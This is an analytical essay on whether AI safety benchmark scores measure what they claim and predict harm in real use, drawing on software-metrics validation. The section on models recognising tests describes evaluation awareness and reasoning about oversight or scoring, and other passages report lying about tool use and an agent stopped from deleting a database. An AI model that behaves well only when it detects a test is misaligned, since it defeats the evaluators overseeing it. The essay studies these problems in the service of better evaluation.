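They hid 20% of the responses, fitted several versions of item response theory to the rest, and tested how well each version predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this with five random splits. They scored each version by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where *p* is the probability the version gave to the actual response. A lower log-loss is better. The last column below converts each log-loss back into a typical value of *p*.

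| Version | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual response |
|---|---|---|
| The same 67% chance of a pass everywhere | 0.63 | 53% |
| One ability (the best such version they compared) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten abilities, with items free to load on any | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three abilities: direct, scenario and copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one for each type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

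The table's first row follows from the average pass rate and isn't from the study. Three abilities did better than one in all five splits, so HarmBench responses don't come from a single tendency to refuse. But item difficulty and one ability together account for more than four fifths of the improvement over the first row, so the HarmBench score is a decent rough summary of these models' responses, even though it mixes several behaviours.

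The study's log-loss of 0.470 for the two-parameter version with one ability looks wrong. A simpler version, in which all items discriminate equally, had a log-loss of 0.330. The simpler version is a special case of the two-parameter one, so it shouldn't fit the training data better, yet the published figures imply that it fitted even those data better. The fitting procedure probably failed to find the best parameters. This doesn't overturn the main result, because three abilities also gave a lower log-loss than one when all items discriminated equally (0.263 against 0.330).

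The copyright items might explain the whole effect, because a model's success on them depends largely on what text it memorised in training, which has little to do with recognising danger. The abilities for direct requests and for scenarios correlated at 0.785, while copyright correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues therefore removed the copyright items and compared one ability with two. Two abilities still did better in every split, but only by 0.278 to 0.293, which raises the typical probability from about 75% to 76%. They don't take this as proof of two distinct attributes. The case for scoring copyright separately is much stronger than the case for separating direct requests from scenarios.

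They also checked whether the developer makes a difference. If one tendency explains the responses, OpenAI and Anthropic models of equal ability should be equally likely to pass any given item. The researchers sorted models into three bands of ability and compared the two developers' models within each band. Pass rates differed by more than expected by chance on thirteen items. When they matched models separately on each of the three abilities, pass rates differed by that much on only one item.

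We would expect this if the single score matches models with different strengths, such as one strong on copyright and one strong on direct requests. But the separate abilities are estimated from the same items under test, so matching on them can also hide real differences between the developers. There were only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and they aren't 32 independent cases because models from one company share much of their training.

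The conclusions apply to HELM's version of HarmBench. The original wraps each request in various attacks and uses a different scorer. Stewart and colleagues note that they themselves proposed "harmful refusal" as the attribute, and that HELM's developers never claimed to measure it.

### Eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied eight benchmarks together, rather than the items within one. They estimated the ability of 134 models on each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The CFI passed its usual threshold with three factors, but the RMSEA never did. The researchers prefer three factors but consider only "at least two" firmly established.

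| Factor, as they named it | Benchmarks | Scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | AI models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of fixed phrases |

Some of these groups are odd. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test refusal of harmful requests, but Do-Not-Answer shares a factor with a test of common misconceptions, and AdvBench shares one with a benchmark about health. Do-Not-Answer's factor is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.

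The scorers may be part of the reason. Those for both benchmarks on the third factor search for fixed phrases, while AI models score all four on the first. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* gives some support for this. Across its benchmarks, a shared format and scorer type predicted a high correlation about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Its gender and race bias results within one benchmark also correlated more strongly than the gender bias results from two different benchmarks. The two cohesion metrics that passed may be a similar case in software, since both came from Understand.

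A benchmark's scores can also correlate more strongly with tests of another concept than with tests of the one it names, and the reason can be clear from its items. In one part of the DecodingTrust benchmark, a model predicts whether a described person earns more than $50,000 a year, and differences in its predictions between groups count as bias. A model that knows more about real inequality may show larger differences, and the scores correlate more strongly with tests of knowledge than with other tests of bias. By contrast, scores on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, correlated far more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with any type of capability test.

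### What an average can hide

The headline score in HELM Safety averages five datasets. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the results for six models from 2025:

| Model | Average | HarmBench | Range of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
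| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.92 to 0.97 |

HarmBench accounts for about four fifths of the gap between GPT-5 and Grok-4. The other datasets mostly raise every average. So although the headline score covers five tests, a comparison based on it mainly reflects HarmBench, and a quarter of HarmBench is about copyright.

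Two models can also have the same HarmBench score for very different reasons. These two are invented:

| Kind of request | Items | Model A passes | Model B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 199 | 189 (95%) | 139 (70%) |
| In a scenario | 99 | 89 (90%) | 69 (70%) |
| Copyright | 100 | 20 (20%) | 90 (90%) |
| Total | 398 | 298 (75%) | 298 (75%) |

Model B fails 60 direct requests and Model A fails 10, so a company worried about weapons or fraud should prefer A. A company worried mainly about lawsuits from publishers should prefer B. The total score doesn't help either company choose, because it is 75% for both models.

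An average can rank the worse model first. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that this is possible for any weighted average that gives every component some weight. With five equally weighted benchmarks, a model that scores 0 on HarmBench and 1 on the other four averages 0.80 and ranks above a model that scores 0.79 on all five. Similarly, a class with nine methods of complexity 1 and one method of complexity 41 has an average complexity of 5, well under McCabe's limit of 10. The financial paper's remedy is to set a minimum for each critical component and use the average only to rank the systems that meet every minimum.

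Combining unrelated measures can still be reasonable. Doctors rate newborn babies with the Apgar score, a sum of five signs that are each included because they matter medically. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* points out that these signs need not correlate with one another. HELM's developers likewise chose their datasets to cover different risks, so the HELM average can summarize those risks even if analysis finds several factors. But the average can't be read as the amount of one attribute, and someone has to justify its weights.

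The weights in a combined score matter most when its components disagree. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, 2026) found no evidence that models rank similarly across different aspects of safety. Agreement was 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings. If rankings really differ that much, the weights largely determine which model comes first.

Weighting every metric equally is also a choice. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so a suite that includes both counts nearly the same behaviour twice. For software, Arif and colleagues advise against averaging metrics and recommend factor scores, which weight each metric by how closely it follows its factor. This would keep eleven counts of lines and statements from outweighing two cohesion metrics, because size and cohesion would each get one score. Factor scores only combine metrics of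 the same attribute, so a team would still have to decide how much weight to give cohesion compared with size.

A more consistent composite is also not always a better one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones. Models that did well on the first two tended to do badly on the third, and the average correlation among the three was −0.18. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the average correlation to 0.78 and made the composite much easier to estimate from a few items. The reversed composite measures strictness very consistently, but a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get the top score.

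## Whether AI safety scores predict harm in use

Correlations among tests can show what a set of scores has in common, but not whether a model with better scores does less harm. Finding that out requires comparing the scores with a record of harm. Software engineers have long kept such records. When a user reports a failure, a programmer traces it to a file or class, repairs the code and logs the change. *Validating Object-oriented Design Metrics* (2000) studied a commercial XML editor, using as its outcome whether a class had a fault that appeared after release.

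These records suit statistical analysis. One release can contain hundreds of classes, each a separate observation. Many faults appear within months, and much of the code remains in the next release, where researchers can test the same metric again.

### Which software metrics held up

Jabangwe, Börstler and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical evidence on the link between object-oriented measures and external quality attributes*, pooled 99 studies. (Nilson and colleagues cited this review.) Of these, 68 concerned reliability, which nearly always meant faults or defects. The reviewers counted how often each metric had a statistically significant association with the outcome:

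| Metric | Data sets | Significant | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 33 | 91% | 6% |
| Methods weighted by complexity | 83 | 78% | 1% |
| Lines of code | 87 | 68% | 9% |
| Response for a class | 76 | 66% | 7% |
| Coupling between objects | 94 | 64% | 3% |
| Lack of cohesion (original version) | 71 | 46% | 24% |
| Number of direct subclasses | 79 | 29% | 39% |
| Depth of inheritance | 79 | 25% | 43% |

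Most of the remaining results were unclear, for instance because a study gave no significance level. Without these, coupling was significant about 95% of the time and depth of inheritance 37%. Of the 23 significant results for subclasses, 22 had the opposite sign to Basili and colleagues' result.

Radjenović and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2013, after reviewing 106 papers on fault prediction. According to Jabangwe and colleagues, Radjenović's team found that coupling, response for a class and weighted methods predicted faults better than the other three Chidamber and Kemerer metrics. Lack of cohesion was a weak predictor, and the two inheritance metrics were unreliable. The 4% from the static analysis tools therefore seems too high, since four of the 13 accepted entries were for depth of inheritance, one of the two unreliable metrics.

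A count of significant results doesn't show how strong an association is, or how much of it is due to class size. The data sets also overlap, because 13 of the 99 studies used the programming tool Eclipse and nine used the same NASA data. *A tertiary study on links between source code metrics and external quality*, which covers 15 reviews, found that their results sometimes contradict each other. *A Systematic Literature Review on Fault Prediction Performance in Software Engineering*, by Hall, Beecham and colleagues, found 208 studies of fault prediction, but only 36 reported enough about their context and methods to be included in its synthesis.

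Even a useful model misses many faulty components. One team covered by the Jabangwe review fitted a model to one release of Eclipse and tested it on the next, for five pairs of releases. On average, the model flagged 45% of the faulty components and 9% of the sound ones. This would help a manager decide where to test first, but it wouldn't justify skipping the components the model didn't flag.

Only 31 of the 99 studies concerned maintainability, although companies spend a great deal on maintenance. Jabangwe and colleagues suggest that fault data are often easier to get than data on effort. If so, researchers' choice of which claims about metrics to test depended on the available records, and the same could happen with AI safety scores.

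### What could serve as the outcome for AI

Incident reports come closest to measuring real harm. But they don't include the number of uses that went well, so fifty complaints about one model and ten about another may only mean that the first has more users. Someone also has to notice the harm, connect it to the AI system and find out which version of the model was running.

Companies also find misuse by monitoring their own services, but the number of cases they find depends on how hard they look. A better detector would make a model appear more dangerous even if people misused it no more than before.

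A third possibility is to audit a random sample of real conversations. This gives a rate of bad replies, and the company knows which model produced each one. An auditor can see that a model gave dangerous medical advice but usually can't see whether the user followed it. The audit therefore measures bad behaviour in use, which may not lead to harm, just as a fault in the code may not lead to a failure.

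Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how well current safety practices work. Several jurisdictions have begun to introduce incident reporting, but too recently for anyone to know how useful it will be.

Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the real world. They attribute it to benchmarks that don't measure what they are meant to, scores that don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and failures that no tester anticipated. For the second cause, they cite a study of models given extra training to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the original models to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet had similar benchmark scores. In a medical study of more than 300,000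 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

Both studies show that a model can score well and still behave badly, but they leave open whether models with better scores tend to cause less harm. A model with a higher medical score might still give fewer unsafe answers than one with a lower score. In the study of warm models, researchers found the errors with their own tests, so Bengio and colleagues go too far when they take it to imply that some harms surface only in deployment. The study is better evidence that the standard benchmarks were the wrong tests.

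### Forecasts for three releases of GPT-5

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well simulating a new model's use forecasts what the model does after release. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, dated between August 2025 and March 2026. They made the GPT-5.1 and 5.2 forecasts retrospectively, and revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after that model's release, once they had improved the simulation.

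Their method, deployment simulation, starts with a real conversation between a user and the current model. The researchers cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. AI graders check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment and lying about tool use. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once it is released, the same graders check a sample of its real conversations.

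Williams and colleagues also checked the tests that OpenAI had been reporting in its system cards, called Challenging Prompts. These consist of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and they cover nine of the 20 categories. With three changes of model, there were 27 occasions on which a type of misbehaviour could become more or less common. The table shows how often each method got the direction right:

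| Comparisons | Number | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| Real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 13 | 12 | 7 |

For the larger changes, the system card scores predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13 comparisons, hardly better than a coin toss. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score while the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. In the other three, the score moved in the wrong direction. With so few comparisons, even if they were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 25% to 81%.

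The simulation can also forecast the rate itself. Across 60 combinations of category and model, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because rates differ enormously between categories. In GPT-5.4's replies, fabricated facts were about 90 times as common as help with self-harm, and any sensible forecast would put them in that order. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates.

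Williams and colleagues tested the same comparison formally. They preregistered their hypotheses and froze the revised forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The simulation did better than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). It did better than estimates based on Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). They don't treat the second result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

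The simulation is most useful when a new model differs from the old one. The rate of lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, and the simulation had predicted 198. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

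OpenAI had earlier estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000. The graders later found 63 per 100,000. If the measurements are comparable, the real rate was about a third higher than the forecast, which is close enough to be useful for most decisions.

This is much better evidence than most safety scores have, but the outcome is still a grader's label. If a grader misses a certain kind of harassment in the simulation, it will probably miss it in real use too, and the forecast will look accurate. In the fault studies, by contrast, the outcome came from people who had no part in computing the metric. The sample also leaves out business customers, programmers who call the models directly, temporary chats and users who don't let OpenAI use their data. People planning something harmful may well prefer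 to use the models in these ways.

Outside researchers can run a weaker version of this exercise with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were correct about the direction of change 64% of the time. That is accurate enough to catch a large change in a common kind of misbehaviour, at least for OpenAI's models.

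### From a refusal rate to exposure

An evaluator without access to private traffic can try to calculate how often users will meet harmful content. Yu and colleagues propose this formula:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate comes from a benchmark, and prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. Yu and colleagues illustrate the formula with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They take its refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and the prevalences from WildChat. Two of their four printed results don't follow from the numbers beside them:

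| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed exposure | Recomputed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The main table apparently swapped the refusal rates and the results for the two categories but left the prevalences in place. The paper's appendix gives the refusal rates the other way round, 0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content. With those rates, the exposure is 0.152 × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0012 for violence and 0.194 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0115 for sexual content. The mistake matters to a reader deciding where to act first, because sexual content has about ten times the exposure of violence, while the main table shows about a tenth.

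The general point still holds after the correction. Refusal rates between 0.8 and 1 look similar, but the corresponding exposures range from about 11 to 11,500 per million queries.

The formula's accuracy depends on how closely the benchmark's prompts match real ones. An AI model wrote most of the prompts in AIR 2024, and real users may ask for milder things or word their requests more cleverly. A reply that isn't a refusal may also be harmless. The results of Williams and colleagues offer a rough check. Among comparable categories, they also found that disallowed sexual content was the most common in GPT-5.4's replies and help with self-harm was among the rarest. But the rate for sexual content was about 0.0011, a tenth of the formula's figure for Haiku. The models, users and definitions all differ, so this doesn't refute the formula. A proper test would apply the formula to a model before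 release and compare the result with an audit afterwards.

These scores also don't account for persistent users, such as someone who keeps rephrasing a refused request for self-harm instructions. If each attempt had an independent 2.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 20% (1 − 0.978¹⁰). People who try ten times may also be the most likely to act on the answer.

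Nor does the formula include severity, so a crude joke and a plan for an attack each count once. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying by the harm per case, and they work through an example about copyright:

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Queries per year on a medium-sized platform | 3.65 million |
| Share that are jailbreak attempts | 1% |
| Share of those that succeed, for GPT-4 Turbo | 0.6% |
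| Share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% |
| Typical damages | $31,591 |

The product is about $14,000 a year, which the paper rounds to $10,000 and presents as an illustration. Several factors are guesses. For instance, the 1% covers jailbreaks of every kind, not just those aimed at copyrighted text. The damages figure is also too low for an expected loss, because it is the middle of a logarithmic scale. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread that the paper reports, the average award is about 13 times as high, because a few awards are enormous. The expected liability would then be nearly $180,000. For any harm with rare, very large losses, the tail of the distribution can matter more than the refusal rate.

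Exposure also depends on how many people use a model. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of teenagers' mental health conversations. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard in 12.5% of cases, but the estimated burden of harm was 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A parent choosing between the two models would find the failure rate more useful than the burden figure, which would better suit a public health agency.

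### Models that recognise a test

Code can't recognise a test, but a language model can, and OpenAI reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are. They showed complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each record came from a test or real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's own reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated, and for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about how someone will oversee or score its work.

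| Measure | Real use | Older tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy calls the record a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model reasons about oversight or scoring | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |
| The model states that it is being evaluated | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The first row shows what the model can detect when asked, not what it notices unprompted. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The simulated conversations came much closer to real use, within a factor of 2.6 on all three measures, as expected, since they are real conversations up to the last reply.

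Developers are starting to use such comparisons to check their tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real traffic. A much higher rate in the evaluations suggests that they are contrived. Beam's developers sensibly caution that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that a model that points out a jailbreak attempt may be doing what it should.

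A safety score could have predictive validity even if every model detected that it was being tested, as long as models with better scores also behaved better in use, release after release. But that relationship could break without warning. An evaluator might fit it on models that behave the same way in tests and in use, then apply it to a model that behaves well only in tests. The change would show up only in data from after release, when people were already using the model.

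### Rare harms and short-lived models

Some of the harms that matter most have rarely been recorded. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing one. Even if a sample of *n* conversations contains no cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. For the 700,000 conversations sampled for GPT-5.4, that limit would be roughly four per million, or about 400 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

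Models also don't stay in use for long. OpenAI's sample for GPT-5.1 runs from 12 November to 9 December 2025, and the one for GPT-5.2 begins two days later. A month is enough to count offensive replies, but not to find out whether users became dependent on the model or someone used its advice to build a weapon. A new software release keeps most of the old classes, so a fault that appears later is still evidence about them. A new AI model may share little with its predecessor that a tester could identify and track.

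Another problem is that there are few models to compare. El Emam and colleagues could compare 174 classes from a single system, while Williams and colleagues had four models from one company. Collecting more conversations makes each model's rate more precise but doesn't increase the number of models. The rates also change while a model is in use. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more during one model's period of use than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of that.

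### Substitute outcomes

Validation may still be possible, because a score can be compared with something more frequent than the final harm. Software researchers do the same when they use faults found in testing as a stand-in for failures in use.

For rare events, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where they are likely, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Suppose the failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations happens only in conversations about chemistry, which make up 1% of the total. Its rate among those is 1 in 100,000. A random sample of a million conversations includes only about 10,000 on chemistry, with 0.1 expected failures. A sample of a million chemistry conversations should contain about ten failures, and multiplying the failure rate in that sample by 1% gives the overall rate. This works only if the evaluators know which conversations are likely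 to contain the failure, and it can't reveal a danger from a new ability that nobody has used yet.

Near misses are another candidate. When a monitor stops an agent from deleting a database, no harm occurs, but the company learns that the agent tried. Near misses should be far more common than the disasters they resemble, so enough could accumulate to study before the next model arrives. Researchers would still need to show that models with more near misses also cause more damage, perhaps starting with minor damage such as lost files. They would have to assume that the same relationship holds for catastrophes.

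Researchers can also validate a staged test by checking how closely it reproduces real events. Williams and colleagues did this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to the coding agent Codex. An unreleased agent can't safely work on live systems, so another AI model simulated its tools' responses. A judge then compared the real and simulated endings of each task and tried to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

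The judge and the imitating model were both versions of GPT-5.4, so a stronger model might still detect the difference. But when the researchers ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use. A company could repeat that comparison for each new model and learn within weeks whether the simulation still matched real use.

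## Whether only validated measures should count

OpenAI's simulation of how people use ChatGPT is unusual among safety measures, because researchers have compared its forecasts with what models did after release. Most measures lack that kind of public evidence, but developers still have to decide which ones to publish, and companies and governments have to decide which ones to rely on. They could follow any of four rules:

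- The strict rule: report only measures that independent studies have validated for the stated use.
- The labelling rule: report every measure, with a grade for the evidence behind it.
- The claim rule: state what each score is supposed to show, and give enough evidence for that claim.
- The open rule: publish as much as possible, including individual responses, and let readers judge.

The five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared ranked models very differently on privacy. Under the strict rule, a company would leave out a privacy score from any one of them. Under the labelling rule, it would publish the score with a warning that other benchmarks rank models differently. Under the claim rule, it could write that the model complied with 12 of 100 particular requests, but not that the model protects privacy better than a rival. Under the open rule, it would release the model's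 responses so that anyone could try another scorer.

### Forty tests at once

One reason to count only validated measures is that many benchmarks are, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), "largely useless, misleading" because they systematically lack evidence for construct validity. The paper cites a review by Bean and colleagues, which found that slightly less than half of 445 benchmarks had no reported validation, not even a written rationale. A reader may be better off with no score than with a misleading one, because a high "harmlessness" score discourages further checking. For software, Meneely and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a metric, and warn that metrics will flood the field without agreed rules.

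A long list of measures causes trouble even if each one is good. Suppose a company compares a new model with its predecessor on 40 independent tests, and each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

and the company should expect two. If it gets used to dismissing false alarms, it may dismiss a real one too. It could instead demand stronger evidence from each test. Lowering the 5% to 0.05 / 40 = 0.125% brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. But a test that had an 80% chance of detecting a certain real deterioration would then have only about a 34% chance.

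Tests in a real suite usually overlap, so 87% is too high. If all 40 tests always gave the same result, the chance would be 5%. The true figure for most suites is between the two.

A developer with forty scores can also choose to publish only the flattering ones. Suppose two models are equally safe, and the difference between their scores on each test has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, as it would for refusal rates on 200 prompts. On the test that favors it most, the new model will lead by about 6 points on average. By publishing only the best few results, the developer can make a convincing case for progress with accurate numbers.

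Validation alone fixes neither problem, since 40 validated tests would raise just as many false alarms by chance. The strict rule helps only by shortening the list, because the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% with four tests and 87% with 40. A developer could get most of the same benefit by naming a few main tests before running them and then publishing all the results. Repeating each test that raised an alarm, with fresh prompts, would also cut the chance of a false alarm across all 40 tests to about 10%. However, repetition won't correct a faulty scorer, because a classifier that flags refusals for mentioning bombs will flag them again.

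### What a strict rule would leave out

A new risk has no validated measure at first, because nobody can compare a score with harm that hasn't happened yet. Yu and colleagues sorted 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk they cover, and 170 test only known risks. Another 33 look for new forms of risks that people already anticipate, such as jailbreaks that a program invents. Five test problems that machine learning researchers have documented elsewhere but rarely treat as safety problems, such as worse performance on unfamiliar data, and two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. A rule that counted only validated measures would favour the 170, because known risks are the easiest to validate against past cases. Readers might also mistake a short list of approved measures for a complete one, and only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

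Validation can also take longer than a model stays in use. If a successor arrives within weeks, as GPT-5.2 did, few people will still be using the original model by the time a six-month independent study of it is finished. Evaluators can validate a measure on older models and apply it to a new one, but they then have to assume that the new model resembles the older ones.

A rule that only validated measures may be published could help a company hide bad news. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had a respectable reason to leave out the worrying result of its test of covert influence campaigns, which it considered inconclusive.

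Warnings and reassurances therefore need different standards. An alarm from an unvalidated test is a good reason to investigate a model, even though a good score on the same test would be a poor reason to release it. But anyone who runs enough tests can produce an alarm, so an alarm should not automatically lead to a ban.

### The software precedent

The engineering association IEEE (1998) set out the strict rule in standard 1061, a methodology for software quality metrics that replaced a 1992 version. Under the standard, much of which is reproduced in the course notes *Software Quality Metrics*, teams should "use only validated metrics" to assess quality. They can still collect other metrics, which they should keep as candidates for later analysis.

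The standard treats a metric as validated if it is a direct metric, which doesn't depend on a measure of any other attribute, or if it has a statistical association with a direct metric. The standard's example of a direct metric is mean time to failure, which measures reliability. The tests are nearly the same as Schneidewind's six criteria, and each organisation sets its own thresholds.

The standard's worked examples use demanding thresholds. In one, a metric has to explain at least 70% of the variation in the quality factor. Coupling in the study by Basili and colleagues falls far short, with an R² of 0.068, although that figure comes from a different kind of regression. In another example, a forecast may be off by at most 25% of the actual value. OpenAI's harassment forecast for GPT-5.4 would narrowly fail, because it was just over 25% below the measured rate. These thresholds are only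 illustrations, but they show that whether a measure counts as validated depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

The standard's details are more flexible than the slogan. A metric that passes only one test may still be used for the purpose that test covers, such as tracking changes in quality. Teams must validate a metric again before using it in a different setting. Each metric's record includes a "validation history" of the projects that used it and the criteria it met. The standard therefore already combines a strict rule with a claim rule and a kind of label.

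Kaner and Bond (2004), in *Software Engineering Metrics*, argued against exempting direct metrics from validation. One of their examples is mean time to failure, which looks simple. Suppose two people each meet their first failure after two weeks. One has used the program for 10 minutes a day, or 2 hours and 20 minutes in total, while the other has run it around the clock, for 336 hours. The mean time to failure is the same, but the reliability is terrible for the first person and tolerable for the second.

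Even what counts as a "failure" is unclear. In a word processor from 1981, the command "DL" deleted a line and "LS" scrolled by sentences, so some users typed "DS" to delete a sentence. That command deleted the whole screen, and users couldn't undo it. The manual described this behaviour, so a tester who counts only departures from the specification would record no failure. Kaner and Bond concluded that all metrics need validation, including the supposedly direct ones.

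Their criticism exposes a gap in any strict rule. Researchers validate a measure by comparing it with an outcome, but someone has to validate the outcome too. For example, the evidence for OpenAI's forecasts is only as good as the AI graders that labelled the real conversations. This chain of checks has to stop somewhere, preferably at an outcome that people can observe without much interpretation, such as a deleted file.

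Kaner and Bond also considered correlation a weak and risky substitute for a model of how the attribute being measured produces the number. They proposed ten questions about any metric, including its purpose, its scope, its natural variability and the side effects of using it. They wrote that validation matters more when the stakes are higher. A rough bug count may be good enough to help a programmer notice her own habits, but some companies award bonuses to testers by the number of bugs they find. This can be unfair, because a tester can work efficiently on a part of the program with no defects and have nothing to report.

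People seem to have hardly followed the standard. According to its own text, predictive metrics had seldom been validated. In 2004, Kaner and Bond searched a large index of computing literature and found only 109 references containing the phrase "construct validity", many of them in passing. In *Evaluating Usefulness of Software Metrics* (2013), Bouwers, van Deursen and Visser observed that researchers often check a metric's mathematical properties or compare it with other metrics without analysing whether it is useful in a real evaluation. Nilson and colleagues later found support for only 13 of 307 entries in the tools' lists.

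*Challenges in Software Metrics Adoption* (Cernau, Dioşan and Serban, 2025) surveyed developers in the Romanian city of Cluj-Napoca. Those who didn't use metrics mainly cited lack of awareness and lack of proper prioritisation, so a lack of validation doesn't seem to be why developers avoid them.

IEEE reaffirmed standard 1061 in 2009, made it inactive in March 2020, and has no active project to revise it. The status, "inactive-reserved", applies to standards that have gone ten years without a revision, so it doesn't mean that IEEE rejected the idea. The history shows that publishing a voluntary rule isn't enough when validation costs money and tool makers can sell unvalidated metrics just as easily. It doesn't show that strictness fails when people try it, because few seem to have tried.

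### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, give the fullest argument for the claim rule. They start from a point the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl made in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." An AI system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is fair evidence that it can answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, because expert reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability.

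Their method has three steps. The evaluator asks whether the claim concerns something observable or a construct, then whether the test measured that very thing or something else. If it measured something else, the evaluator asks whether the score supports the claim directly or only by way of a construct. The wider the gap, the more evidence the claim needs. Applied to a test of requests about weapons, the method gives:

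| Claim | Relation to the test | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 95% of requests like these | The test measured this directly | The prompts cover the relevant requests, and the result holds for other wordings and settings |
| Users will rarely get help with weapons | A different observable outcome | Earlier scores forecast how often it happened in use |
| The model is harmless | A construct | The score agrees with other tests of harmlessness and not with tests of unrelated attributes |

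The last claim would also need an account of how harmlessness relates to other attributes, such as knowledge and honesty. Salaudeen and colleagues call such an account a nomological network and note that AI researchers don't yet have one. The second claim doesn't need one, because if a refusal rate reliably forecasts misuse, a company can use it for that purpose while experts still argue about what harmlessness is.

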